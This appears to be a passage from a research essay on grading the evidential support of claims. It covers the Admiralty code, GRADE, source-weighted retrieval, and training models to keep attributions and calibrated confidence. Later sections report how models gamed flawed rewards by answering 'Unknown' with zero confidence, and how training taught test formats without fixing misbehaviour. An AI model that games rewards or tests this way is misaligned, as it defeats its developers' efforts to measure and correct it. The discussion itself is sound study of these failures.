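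### The Admiralty code

British naval intelligence developed the best-known scale for this purpose during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. The Admiralty code gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information. These are the labels that the US Army used in the 1970s:

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A. Completely reliable | 1. Confirmed by other sources |
| B. Usually reliable | 2. Probably true |
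| C. Fairly reliable | 3. Possibly true |
| D. Not usually reliable | 4. Doubtfully true |
| E. Unreliable | 5. Improbable |
| F. Reliability cannot be judged | 6. Truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends mainly on how often the source has been right before, and the number on how well the report fits everything else the evaluator knows. Evaluators are supposed to choose the two independently, so an unlikely report from a trusted source gets A5.

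The code works badly on the example article. Claim 1 might get B2. But a reader doesn't know who the official in claim 2 is and has no track record for Talvio, so both sources get an F. Claim 4 has no source to rate, so F is the nearest fit. If the reader also has nothing to check these claims against, all three get F6. The code would then give the same rating to a leak, a vendor claim and a number of unknown origin, which a careful summary should keep distinct.

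Knowing more about Talvio would not entirely solve this. An evaluator could lower its letter if its earlier claims had proved false, but the letter describes a source's general record and can't show that the source has a stake in a particular claim. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) mention Icard's proposal to rate sources as honest, imprecise or dishonest. That comes closer, but an honest company can still choose to advertise its most flattering figure.

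### Do evaluators keep the two ratings apart?

Raters mostly don't judge a source's reliability (A to F) independently of the information's accuracy (1 to 6). *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes an Army field exercise in which the matching pairs (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 and F6) made up 87% of all ratings, and B2 alone made up 74%. Fewer than half of the reports carried both ratings.

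Samet then tested 37 Army captains near the end of an intelligence course. He gave them one of a report's two ratings and asked how likely each value of the other rating was. Ten captains answered as though the ratings were independent, as the Army manual required. The other 27 expected the two ratings to match. They thought, for example, that a "fairly reliable" source would most likely have supplied "possibly true" information. When Samet asked directly, 24 of the 37 said they could not really make the two judgements independently.

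The captains weren't obviously wrong, since reliable sources do tend to supply true information, and anyone estimating whether a report is true should consider who sent it. But if the number in a B2 rating already takes the source into account, a reader who adjusts for both the letter and the number counts the source twice. A model that assigned both ratings could easily pick up the captains' habit.

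Accuracy was much harder to rate than reliability. In a study that Samet cites, officers on an intelligence course gave different ratings from the school's answers about one time in seven for the source's reliability and about half the time for the information's accuracy. A flow diagram designed to guide them made no difference.

### What readers make of a rating

People agree far more about the order of ratings than about the probabilities those ratings stand for. Samet asked the captains how likely an event was if a report of it had only one rating. For a "fairly reliable" source, their answers averaged 57% but ranged from 40% to 80%. For "possibly true", they averaged 61%, with the same range. When the captains gave probabilities for all 25 combinations of A to E with 1 to 5, the average rank correlation between two captains was 0.89. So if a model called claim 3 "possibly true", readers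 would know roughly how it ranked against other claims, but two readers' estimates of its probability could differ by 40 points.

Replacing the words with numbers would fix that misunderstanding, if the model had good grounds for the numbers. Eighteen of the captains wanted any new scale to have both words and numbers, 11 wanted only numbers and eight wanted only words. Samet suggested a single number for the likelihood that a report is true, taking the source's record into account.

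In his tests, the information rating affected the captains' estimates more than the source rating did. Lowering the information rating by one level reduced their estimates by about 15 points, while lowering the source rating by one level reduced them by 7 points. They thought an event was 87% likely after a C1 report but 74% likely after an A3 report.

Kelly and colleagues found a more even balance between the letter and the number in two larger experiments. They showed codes such as A5 and E1, without any report, to 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Participants rated each code from 0 to 100 on several questions. Both parts of the code had large effects on the analysts' ratings (generalised eta squared of 0.51 for the letter and 0.48 for the number, on a scale where 0 means no effect) and about half as much effect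 on the public's (0.27 and 0.26).

The wording of the question changed how people weighed the source against the content. When Kelly and colleagues asked how *accurate* the information was likely to be, people usually gave the letter (source) and the number (content) similar weight, except that analysts rated E1 slightly above A5 (d = 0.27, a small effect). When the question was how *trustworthy* the information was, analysts favoured the code with the better source in all three comparisons, and the public did in two. Calling a claim "trustworthy" may therefore lead readers to judge it by its source, even if the label refers to the accuracy of the content. "Accurate" is probably the better word, also because judgements of accuracy most consistently predicted whether people would use the information.

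Kelly and colleagues suggest that Samet's captains may have relied more on the information rating because he gave them a plausible situation, such as an attack on a camp. Even the same person can read a code differently from one task to the next. Kelly and colleagues report that, in Samet's data, the captains' choices between two reports did not match their own probabilities in about a third of cases.

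A second measure of uncertainty can confuse readers too. American intelligence guidance tells analysts to give a probability and a level of confidence separately. Kelly and colleagues object that the two are linked, because an estimate of 99% leaves almost no room for error and it makes little sense to hold it with "low confidence". They cite research in which both analysts and non-experts treated the two as related. An answer that gave Talvio's claim a probability, a confidence level and a source rating would probably be harder to understand than one that said the seller supplied the figure.

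These experiments provide little help with anonymous sources. Claims 2, 3 and 4 would get the code F6, but Kelly and colleagues did not include F or 6 among the codes that people rated. Samet left them out of the tasks in which people judged how likely an event was, because he reasoned that nobody could assign a number to a rating that means "cannot be judged". Participants also saw codes instead of sentences, so the results can't show how far "a ministry official who asked not to be named" lowers a reader's belief.

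### GRADE gives reasons with its ratings

Medicine has a scale that combines the two aims better. Reviewers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate how certain they are about a treatment's effect, given all the studies of it. The rating has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. As *Non-randomised evaluations of strategies to increase participant retention in randomised controlled trials* explains, evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from other studies starts at low. Reviewers then move the rating for stated reasons, which *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* lists:

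- They can lower it for risk of bias, imprecise results, results that disagree, evidence that only indirectly fits the question, or signs that some results went unpublished.
- They can raise it if the effect is large, if a larger dose has a larger effect, or if the remaining flaws in the studies would have made the effect look smaller than it is.

A reviewer can't use GRADE to rate Talvio's claim, because the article describes no study. Suppose Talvio had compared staff turnover at its customers before and after they bought the software. That evidence would start with a rating of low. A reviewer might lower it again because the customers were warehouses rather than restaurants, or because Talvio seemed to have published only its best result. Talvio's interest in selling the software is a good reason to check for selective publication, though GRADE doesn't list it as a separate reason to lower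 a rating.

The answer could then read "very low certainty, because Talvio compared its own customers before and after and published only one result". The owner gets a rating, and she can also see where the figure came from and what to ask the salesperson. She would lose that information if a model kept only "very low".

Reviewers who use GRADE can agree well, although the evidence is patchy. In *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, one reviewer's agreement with three colleagues ranged from a kappa of 0.5 to 1.0 and averaged 0.75. Two reviewers in *Efficacy of different intensities of percutaneous electrolysis for musculoskeletal pain* reached a kappa of 0.85. The second team used a rule to convert the number of serious problems into a level, which may have made agreement easier. Agreement is also easier to reach among co-authors working on the same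 review, and high agreement doesn't prove that the ratings are right. Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, noted that researchers had published a great deal about GRADE but had rarely evaluated it systematically.

GRADE's bigger limitation for a news article is that it rates evidence about effects. It might suit a fuller version of claim 3, but it was not designed for claims about an unemployment rate, a ministry's plans or a count of restaurants.

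### Ranking by type of source

A much cheaper option is to give each type of source a fixed weight. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this on a system that finds documents for a language model to read. Such systems usually rank documents by how closely they match the question. The new method multiplies that match by a weight for the source:

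$$\text{score}(q, d) = \text{sim}(q, d) \times \lambda(s_d)$$

Here sim(q, d) is the similarity between question q and document d, and λ is the weight for the document's source type s_d. The researchers set the weights by hand:

| Source type | Weight |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
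| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

The system picks the 15 most similar documents, applies the weights and keeps the top five. In a test with 10 health questions and 120 documents, the average number of relevant documents in the top five rose from 2.4 to 3.6, but "relevant" only meant on the right topic. The 120 documents included 10 misleading ones that the researchers had written and labelled as AI-generated or user-generated. The average number of these in the top five fell only from 1.6 to 1.4, and the number rose for two questions. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon call the results exploratory because they tested so few questions.

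Like a reliability score for a whole news outlet, these weights can't separate claims within a document. Suppose a system scored each sentence of the example article and gave it the article's weight. Sentence c₁ would rank above sentence c₂ if

$$\text{sim}(q, c_1) \times 0.75 > \text{sim}(q, c_2) \times 0.75$$

The 0.75 cancels out, leaving only similarity. If the owner asked whether scheduling software reduces staff turnover, Talvio's sentence would come first because it matches the question best.

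Giving each document a single weight can even raise a vendor claim's score when a newspaper repeats it. If Talvio's own report has a similarity of 0.80 to the question, it scores 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56. A news article with the same similarity that merely quotes the report scores 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, although the reporter has added only the words "Talvio says". Giving each claim its own weight would avoid this, but the system would first have to work out who stands behind each claim, and it could then simply tell the reader who that is.

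### Who loses under a fixed ranking?

Fixed rankings favour institutions, which can be wrong or have something to gain. A ministry's report on the success of its own subsidy would get the same weight, 0.90, as a statistics office's figures on the subject, even though the ministry has a stake in the answer and the statistics office probably doesn't.

They also discount people who know something at first hand but hold no formal position. In Vincent's guide for journalism students, a "title" is a position of authority, so a coal miner or an eyewitness doesn't have one. The guide still treats lived experience as a good reason to quote someone, such as a person who has been homeless speaking about solutions to homelessness. A system that ranks sources by type can't take that experience into account. If a waiter posted online that half his colleagues quit after their restaurant installed Talvio's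 software, his post could score at most 0.40, even if it matched the question perfectly. It would always rank below Talvio's report, which scores 0.56. One waiter's post is weak evidence, but it isn't obviously worse than Talvio's own figure.

The best reply is that models already have such preferences, as the tests with invented agencies and social media users showed, and nobody wrote those down. Anyone can read a table of eight weights, object that a company's report shouldn't rank so close to an established newspaper, change the number and run the test again. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon did something similar on four of their questions, and found that most of the improvement disappeared when they moved the weights closer together, while spreading them further apart barely changed the results. It would be much harder to run the same check on a preference that a model learned in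 training.

That reply seems right but incomplete, because a rule that people can revise may still drift in one direction if software does the revising. The researchers also let the system adjust its weights after each question, using the correct answers as feedback. After 10 questions, the weight for government sources had risen from 0.90 to 0.995 and the weight for peer-reviewed sources had reached 1. The weights for blogs, user posts and AI-generated text had not moved, because the system updated only the types that reached the top five. The system may therefore rarely raise the weight of a type that starts low.

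It is therefore reasonable to use fixed weights to choose what a model reads first, as long as someone checks what they exclude, but they are a poor guide to what the model should tell the reader to believe.

### When the model thinks a claim is false

The dispute is sharpest when a document gives strong backing to a claim that the model has reason to reject. Suppose the statistics office corrected its youth unemployment figure to 10.9% a week after the example article appeared, and the model knows this. It could summarise claim 1 in three ways:

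| Approach | Summary |
|---|---|
| Silent weakening | The statistics office claims that youth unemployment rose to 11.4%. |
| Faithful report | The statistics office said that youth unemployment rose to 11.4%. |
| Faithful report with a separate note | The statistics office said that youth unemployment rose to 11.4%. (Not in the article: the office later corrected this to 10.9%.) |

Weakening a claim without saying so is the worst of these options. The word "claims" makes a statement sound less well supported, but it doesn't give the reader the right number or show who doubts the statement. If the model's correction is wrong, nobody is likely to notice, because the summary doesn't mention it. Models still tend to distort claims they rate as false, and some reverse them.

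A faithful report without a note is accurate about the article, which is sometimes all the reader wants. A fact-checker comparing how newspapers covered the figure needs each newspaper's wording, including how certain it sounded. But the restaurant owner wants to know the unemployment rate, and the model would give her an old number despite having information showing that it is out of date. Leaving out the note on a false health claim could injure someone.

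The separate note serves both readers because it keeps the article's claims apart from the model's assessment and gives a specific reason that the reader can check. But it makes the summary longer, a later summary may drop it, and it may count as an error in a test that allows only information from the article. Adding a note for every slight doubt would also make the useful ones harder to find. It seems sensible to add a note only when the model can identify what is wrong and the error could affect what the reader does.

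The Admiralty code handles this case similarly. An evaluator who doubts a report from a good source is supposed to leave the report unchanged and mark it B5, so that the next reader sees both the source's standing and the evaluator's doubt. In the Army exercise, though, only 13% of ratings had a letter and number that didn't match. Either good sources hardly ever sent doubtful reports, or evaluators were reluctant to record that a source they trusted might be wrong.

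## Can training teach a model to carry grades into its answers?

Training probably can teach this, but nobody seems to have tried it directly. Researchers have trained models to use credibility labels on documents and to state their own confidence more accurately. The restaurant owner needs something slightly different, an answer that attributes the 30% figure to the company selling the software. Still, a suitable method could draw on both lines of work, which also show several ways it might go wrong. Most of the experiments used open models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, so they are weak evidence of how the strongest systems of late 2026 would respond.

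### Training on credibility labels

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, trained models to use labels that rate a document's credibility as high, medium or low. Models without this training often used such labels badly. When the researchers added the labels to the prompt, Llama 2 7B's score on one set of multi-step questions fell from 31% to 18%.

Their method, credibility-aware generation, has four steps:

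1. Take existing questions with known answers and related documents. Split the documents so that some labels apply to a whole document and others to one sentence.
2. Use a search program to score how well each piece of text matches the question, and turn the scores into the three labels.
3. Give GPT-3.5 the question, the labelled text and the correct answer, and ask it to write an explanation that takes the labels into account.
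4. Fine-tune a model to produce that explanation from the question and the labelled text.

The paper reports about 15,000 training examples, but its breakdown adds up to about 27,000. The table shows the percentage of questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly before and after this training. The "before" scores are for the version that its developer had already tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | Multi-step questions | Questions with outdated documents | Questions with fake news |
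|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no labels | 27.0% | 59.8% | 20.4% |
| Untrained, labels in the prompt | 26.8% | 67.9% | 31.5% |
| Trained, labels in the prompt | 54.0% | 83.5% | 61.3% |

Only part of these gains comes from the labels. The researchers also fine-tuned a control version of Llama 2 7B on the same questions with plain answers, without labels or explanations. Given labelled documents, it answered 38% of the fake-news questions correctly, compared with 44% for the fully trained version. Some of that six-point difference may come from the explanations, which taught the model to reason before answering.

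The trained models still benefited from credibility labels when the labels' meaning changed, which is the most useful result for evidential grades. In training, "high credibility" meant only that the text matched the question. In the fake-news test, it also depended on whether the article came from a reputable news site or a language model had invented it. So a model that has learnt to follow one kind of label may be able to follow another.

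But someone else has to supply the right label. When Pan and colleagues replaced the search program's labels with ones that marked exactly the text supporting the answer, the trained Llama 2 7B improved by an average of 14 points on three sets of questions. The search program's labels would be particularly unhelpful for the example article. If the owner asked whether scheduling software reduces staff turnover, Talvio's sentence would probably get "high credibility" because it matches the question best. The fake-news test did label sources, but it gave each article one label, so claims 1 to 4 would all have received the same one.

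*CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores documents without hand labelling or training the model. It converts each document into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and gives higher scores to documents whose vectors are close to those of the other documents. It then either adds the scores to the prompt or uses them to adjust the model's attention to each document.

The method assumes that a perfectly true document exists and estimates how far each real one is from it. With three documents A, B and C, and squared distances δ between them, the estimate for A is:

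$$d_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\delta_{AB} + \delta_{AC} - \delta_{BC}\right)$$

The credibility score is 1 divided by this distance. In an invented example, A and B are trade magazines that reprint Talvio's press release, and C is an independent trial that found no effect. If δ is 0.2 between the two reprints and 2.0 between each reprint and the trial, A's distance is 0.1 and its score is 10, while the trial's distance is 1.9 and its score is about 0.5. The method can therefore give sources a high score for agreeing with each other even when they copy the same text.

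Adila and colleagues acknowledge that CrEst can fail when more than half of the documents are unreliable, though they expect this to be rare. In their tests, the version that adds scores to the prompt raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 43% to 50% on one set of questions and from 60% to 63% on another. Gemma 7B's results were erratic, with accuracy rising from 43% to 74% on one set and falling from 27% to 23% on another. CrEst gives each document a single score. Like Pan and colleagues, Adila and colleagues mostly measured whether the final answer was right and didn't check whether it told the reader who had made the claim.

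### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers often train models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a confident mistake costs no more than a tentative one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a reward that also depends on how confident the model says it is. Their method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. If a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is:

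$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The table shows the model's reward at different levels of stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.20 |

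If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states its confidence as q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². For any given answer, the model does best by reporting the true chance that it is right, so that q equals p and the average reward is p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. It gains nothing by giving a deliberately wrong answer and correctly reporting no confidence in it.

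Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs to read. For about two thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and comparing the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers. An error of 0.37 means the two differed by 37 percentage points on average.

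| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, but prompted to analyse its uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 52.6% | 0.39 |
| RLCR, without the analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 56.5% | 0.26 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

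The reward improved calibration far more than the prompt did. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty barely helped, whereas the RLCR model stayed fairly well calibrated even without that step. But the improvement was smaller on unfamiliar tests, where the calibration error was still large, at 0.21.

Small changes to the reward can create bad incentives. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions, including one that doubles the penalty for inaccurate confidence. Under that version, a model that has probability p of being correct and honestly reports p as its confidence earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below one half. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0. The model therefore does better by giving such an answer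 to any question it would probably get wrong.

Models did learn to give up. On questions like those in the RLCR experiment, Qwen2.5 3B answered 21% of the hardest ones correctly when rewarded only for correctness, and 20% with the RLCR reward. With the doubled penalty, it answered only 10% correctly. Its accuracy on the easiest questions fell less, from 63% to 53%. On one set of maths problems, it almost entirely stopped giving correct answers. Tan and colleagues found cases where a model trained with a flawed reward replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A reward for grades could have the same flaw if the penalty for a wrong grade is so large that the model learns to leave the claim out.

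In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) sampled several answers to each question, measured how much the answers differed, and trained Qwen2.5-7B to state the uncertainty implied by that spread. Calibration error on familiar kinds of question was 7.2%, compared with 15.7% for training on the Brier score alone. On unfamiliar maths problems, the errors were 3.2% and 33.3%. These results aren't a direct comparison with RLCR, because the model's answers were fixed before training and the Brier version had no reward for correctness.

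### Why confidence training doesn't teach grades

All these methods teach a model to judge its own answers. Suppose the question is how much Talvio's product cuts staff turnover according to the example article, and the answer key says 30%. A model that is 99% likely to read the article correctly does best by answering "30%" with a confidence of 0.99. It would get the same reward if the source were an independent university team. The method of Jenane and colleagues has the same limitation. The model would probably answer "30%" every time, so its answers would have no spread and it would learn to report almost no uncertainty.

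Removing paragraphs from the questions brings RLCR slightly closer to evidential grades, because the model can learn to be less confident when evidence is missing. But this doesn't teach the model to distinguish a statistics office's paragraph from a software company's.

An answer key could instead record how much each product cut turnover, if that were known. Training on thousands of vendor claims with known outcomes might teach a model how often such claims hold up. Some older evidence suggests that models can learn from this kind of data. In *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots from two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. Other training examples agreed with one outlet more often than with the other, and the models learnt to give the more reliable outlet's answers. A model could learn to weigh sources in this way and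 still give the owner only a probability, without mentioning that the seller supplied the figure.

Other researchers have trained models to express confidence in words, which is often called linguistic calibration. Damani and colleagues describe two earlier examples. In 2022, Mielke and colleagues trained a model to write responses that depended on a confidence estimate from a separate probe. In 2024, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues rewarded a model according to how confident it sounded to a second model acting as a listener. Long answers are harder to calibrate because they contain many statements that may deserve different levels of confidence. Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 method that gives each sentence its own confidence score and rewards the model if the score fits a judgement of whether the sentence is true.

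*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) also works sentence by sentence. In its editing step, a model rewrites sentences tagged with confidence levels so that they read naturally, without changing how confident they sound. A developer could replace these tags, which record the model's confidence, with grades such as "vendor claim" and use a similar step to write training examples.

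### Rewards for keeping hedges and attributions

No published study seems to have trained a model to summarise with a reward for keeping the document's hedges and attributions. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, come closest to proposing one. They asked five models to rewrite single sentences from research papers as news. Depending on the model, 44% to 75% of the rewritten sentences sounded either more or less certain than the originals. By the same measure, 24% of news versions written by people also did, although those writers had not been given the same task.

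Better instructions helped only partly. The researchers told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original level of certainty. The average share with altered certainty fell from 64% to 42% for news sentences and from 51% to 40% for paraphrases. The remaining errors made claims sound more certain about as often as less certain. Belem and colleagues suggest training that penalises such changes, but they didn't test it.

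Their measure could supply the reward. GPT-5.4 mini compares the original sentence with the rewritten one, both unlabelled, and picks the one that sounds more certain. Its choices matched the average human judgement better than a typical person's did (a rank correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.34). But the people agreed only weakly with one another (a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25), so the reward would be noisy.

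It would also miss some changes of grade. If a summary changed "Talvio says" to "researchers say", the sentence might sound equally certain but make the figure seem much better supported. The checklist by Sheth and colleagues would be a useful addition because it covers attribution directly. It also covers whether a summary adds words such as "proves" or turns a preliminary finding into an established fact. A judging model's answers to its questions could serve as parts of a reward, once someone had checked each of them against human answers.

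*ATTRICITE* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to find the research paper that a passage cites, with a reward only for choosing the paper the author cited. This could help a model locate a source, but it doesn't teach the model to keep an attribution such as "Talvio says" when it summarises one.

Training has changed two related behaviors, though. Rebuilding the preference pairs halved the faithfulness gap that Zahraei and colleagues measured, and fine-tuning made a small model less influenced by repeated text. It seems reasonable to expect that training could also teach a model to keep attributions.

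### A training method built from tested parts

The method below combines parts that researchers have tested separately. Nobody seems to have tested the whole.

1. Write sets of documents that are identical except for who makes one of the claims.
2. Write target answers that are identical except for the grade they report.
3. Fine-tune the model on these examples.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using a reward for including claims and reporting their grades correctly.
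5. Test the model on kinds of source that never appeared in training.

Claim 3 makes a good example. Rewording it slightly allows two versions of the article to share every word except the source:

| Sentence in the article | Target answer to "Does the software reduce turnover?" |
|---|---|
| Talvio's scheduling software cuts staff turnover by 30%, the company said. | By 30%, according to Talvio, which sells the software. |
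| Talvio's scheduling software cuts staff turnover by 30%, a university team with no ties to the company said. | By 30%, according to a university team with no ties to Talvio. |

The figure stays the same, so the model can't produce the right answer from the figure alone. A third version should give no source, with the target "By 30%, though the article gives no source for this figure."

Some examples should keep the source and change the claim, so that the model doesn't learn to treat every company as a weak source. If Talvio reports the number of young people out of work, the answer should name Talvio without suggesting that it gains from the figure.

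*Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) describes the most similar design that has been tested. Fact-checking models used source-reliability labels sensibly when deciding how confident to be and what to search for, but they also judged whether a claim was true based on the labels. Reinforcement learning could make this worse. Training on examples with swapped labels reduced the problem in a model with 4 billion parameters without making it less accurate, and worked better than changing the reward. That training was meant to make the verdict depend less on the source, whereas here the attribution should depend on it completely. In both cases, the swaps show the model which part of its answer should change. The result is also a reason to try the paired examples before designing an elaborate reward.

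For step 4, a second model could read only the answer and choose a grade for each claim from a list, much as the listener in the 2024 experiment judged confidence. The correct grades are already known because the developers wrote the documents. If a document has n claims, and the answer reports r of them with the right grade and w with the wrong one, a simple reward is:

$$R = \frac{r - k\,w}{n}$$

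Here k sets the penalty for a wrong grade, and an omitted claim earns nothing. With k at 0, this is coverage multiplied by retention, as in the grade-aware score. The table applies it to the four summaries scored there:

| Summary | Right grade | Wrong grade | Reward if k = 0.25 | Reward if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Flat | 0 | 4 | −0.25 | −1.00 |
| "Reportedly" added to every flat claim | 0 | 4 | −0.25 | −1.00 |
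| Claim 1 only, with its source | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The reward also needs a check that the claims themselves are accurate. *MaxIM* (2026) reports that a model trained to write informative summaries of conversations had a contradiction rate of 6.5% without the part of the reward for consistency, compared with 4.3% with the full reward.

A strict word limit would help too. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), as summaries earned higher rewards, they also became longer and closer to copies of the original passage. Without a limit, a model could earn full marks by repeating the whole article and adding a remark about claim 4.

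For step 5, developers could train on claims from software companies, statistics offices and unnamed officials, then test on claims from trade unions, charities and leaked documents. If an article quotes a union on how much membership raises pay, a model that has learnt the general idea should make clear that the figure came from the union, while one that has learnt only to add "which sells the software" probably won't.

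This method mainly trains a model to report how well claims are supported. It doesn't teach the model how much to lower its estimate for a vendor claim, because the training documents have no true answer to compare with. A developer who also wanted to teach that would need claims whose outcomes are known.

### How the training could fail

The model might learn to hedge everything. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a shift in this direction in a model that answers questions about images. After preference training based on another model's ratings, it used hedges such as "appears to be" 2.3 times as often across three tests. This seems to have happened because the rating model favored cautious wording.

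One remedy is to penalise extra hedges. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) gives image captions an allowance of hedges that grows with their length. Each hedge beyond the allowance multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce it by about 39%. Counting hedges would be too crude for documents with mixed evidence, since some contain many hedges that a summary ought to keep. It would be better to penalise only hedges that the document doesn't justify. The reward above does this when it treats "youth unemployment has reportedly reached 11.4%" as a wrong grade.

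Copying is harder to prevent, partly because it often produces accurate summaries. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), models trained only by reinforcement learning copied whole sentences 71% of the time for one set of texts and 98% for another. Their summaries were about 90% and 95% accurate, respectively. A model that copied claims 1 to 3 would also report their grades correctly, so a reader would have little reason to object.

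A model may copy a claim's grade correctly but fail to take it into account when using the claim. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, found that phrases such as "I'm sure it's" and "Wikipedia says it's" strongly affected models' accuracy in answering questions. Phrases expressing certainty lowered accuracy by 7% relative to phrases expressing doubt. The researchers suggest that the models were imitating how people use these phrases online rather than treating them as information about certainty. A trained model might likewise write "according to Talvio, which sells the software" and then calculate the owner's savings as though the 30% were settled.

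Two kinds of test could detect this. One is to move the relevant information away from the claim, for example by explaining three paragraphs earlier what Talvio sells. A model that copies only the nearest sentence would then leave out the seller's interest. The other is to swap the source and ask for an estimate of the savings. The estimate should change even if the question never mentions the source.

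The model may also learn to omit weak claims. Suppose it has a 40% chance of reporting an unnamed official's remark with the right grade. If k is 1, including the remark adds an average of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 to the score before dividing by n, so the model does better by omitting it. If k is 0.25, including it adds 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25. In general, the model does better by omitting a claim whenever its chance of getting the grade right is below k/(1 + k). This is essentially the flaw that made models give up on hard questions in the experiments by Tan and colleagues.

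A low k avoids most of this but penalizes grade inflation only lightly. Developers might start with a low k and raise it as the model improves, while separately checking how many claims from unnamed officials and vendors remain in its answers.

Finally, the model might learn the format of the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem from Anthropic's efforts to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional ethical dilemmas. Training on scenarios similar to the test improved Claude's results on that test but not on separate automated audits. Such training can therefore make a problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it.

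Showing the model good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also explained the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. Another set of examples, in which Claude advised users about their own dilemmas, worked as well as a set of test-like scenarios 28 times larger, and it also improved the audit results. Ethical dilemmas are very different from news summaries, so the same approach might help less here, but it takes little effort to try. Some target answers could explain that Talvio sells the software, so it has a reason to publish its most flattering figure.

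The quality of the examples also mattered. Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour, and leaving out that step raised the rate of misbehaviour from about 1% to 19%. For graded answers, people should at least check a sample of the targets before training. If the model that writes the targets put "the ministry said" for a claim from an unnamed official, the training would teach the error it is meant to remove.

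A model can learn a format especially easily from the paired articles, because they are short and the source always appears beside the claim. Training should vary their length, layout and wording, and the final test should use real articles. People who don't know which model wrote each summary should grade the results. If the trained model does well on invented articles about Talvio but still presents a real company's press release claims as plain fact, it has learnt the format of the exercise without learning to track how well claims are supported.
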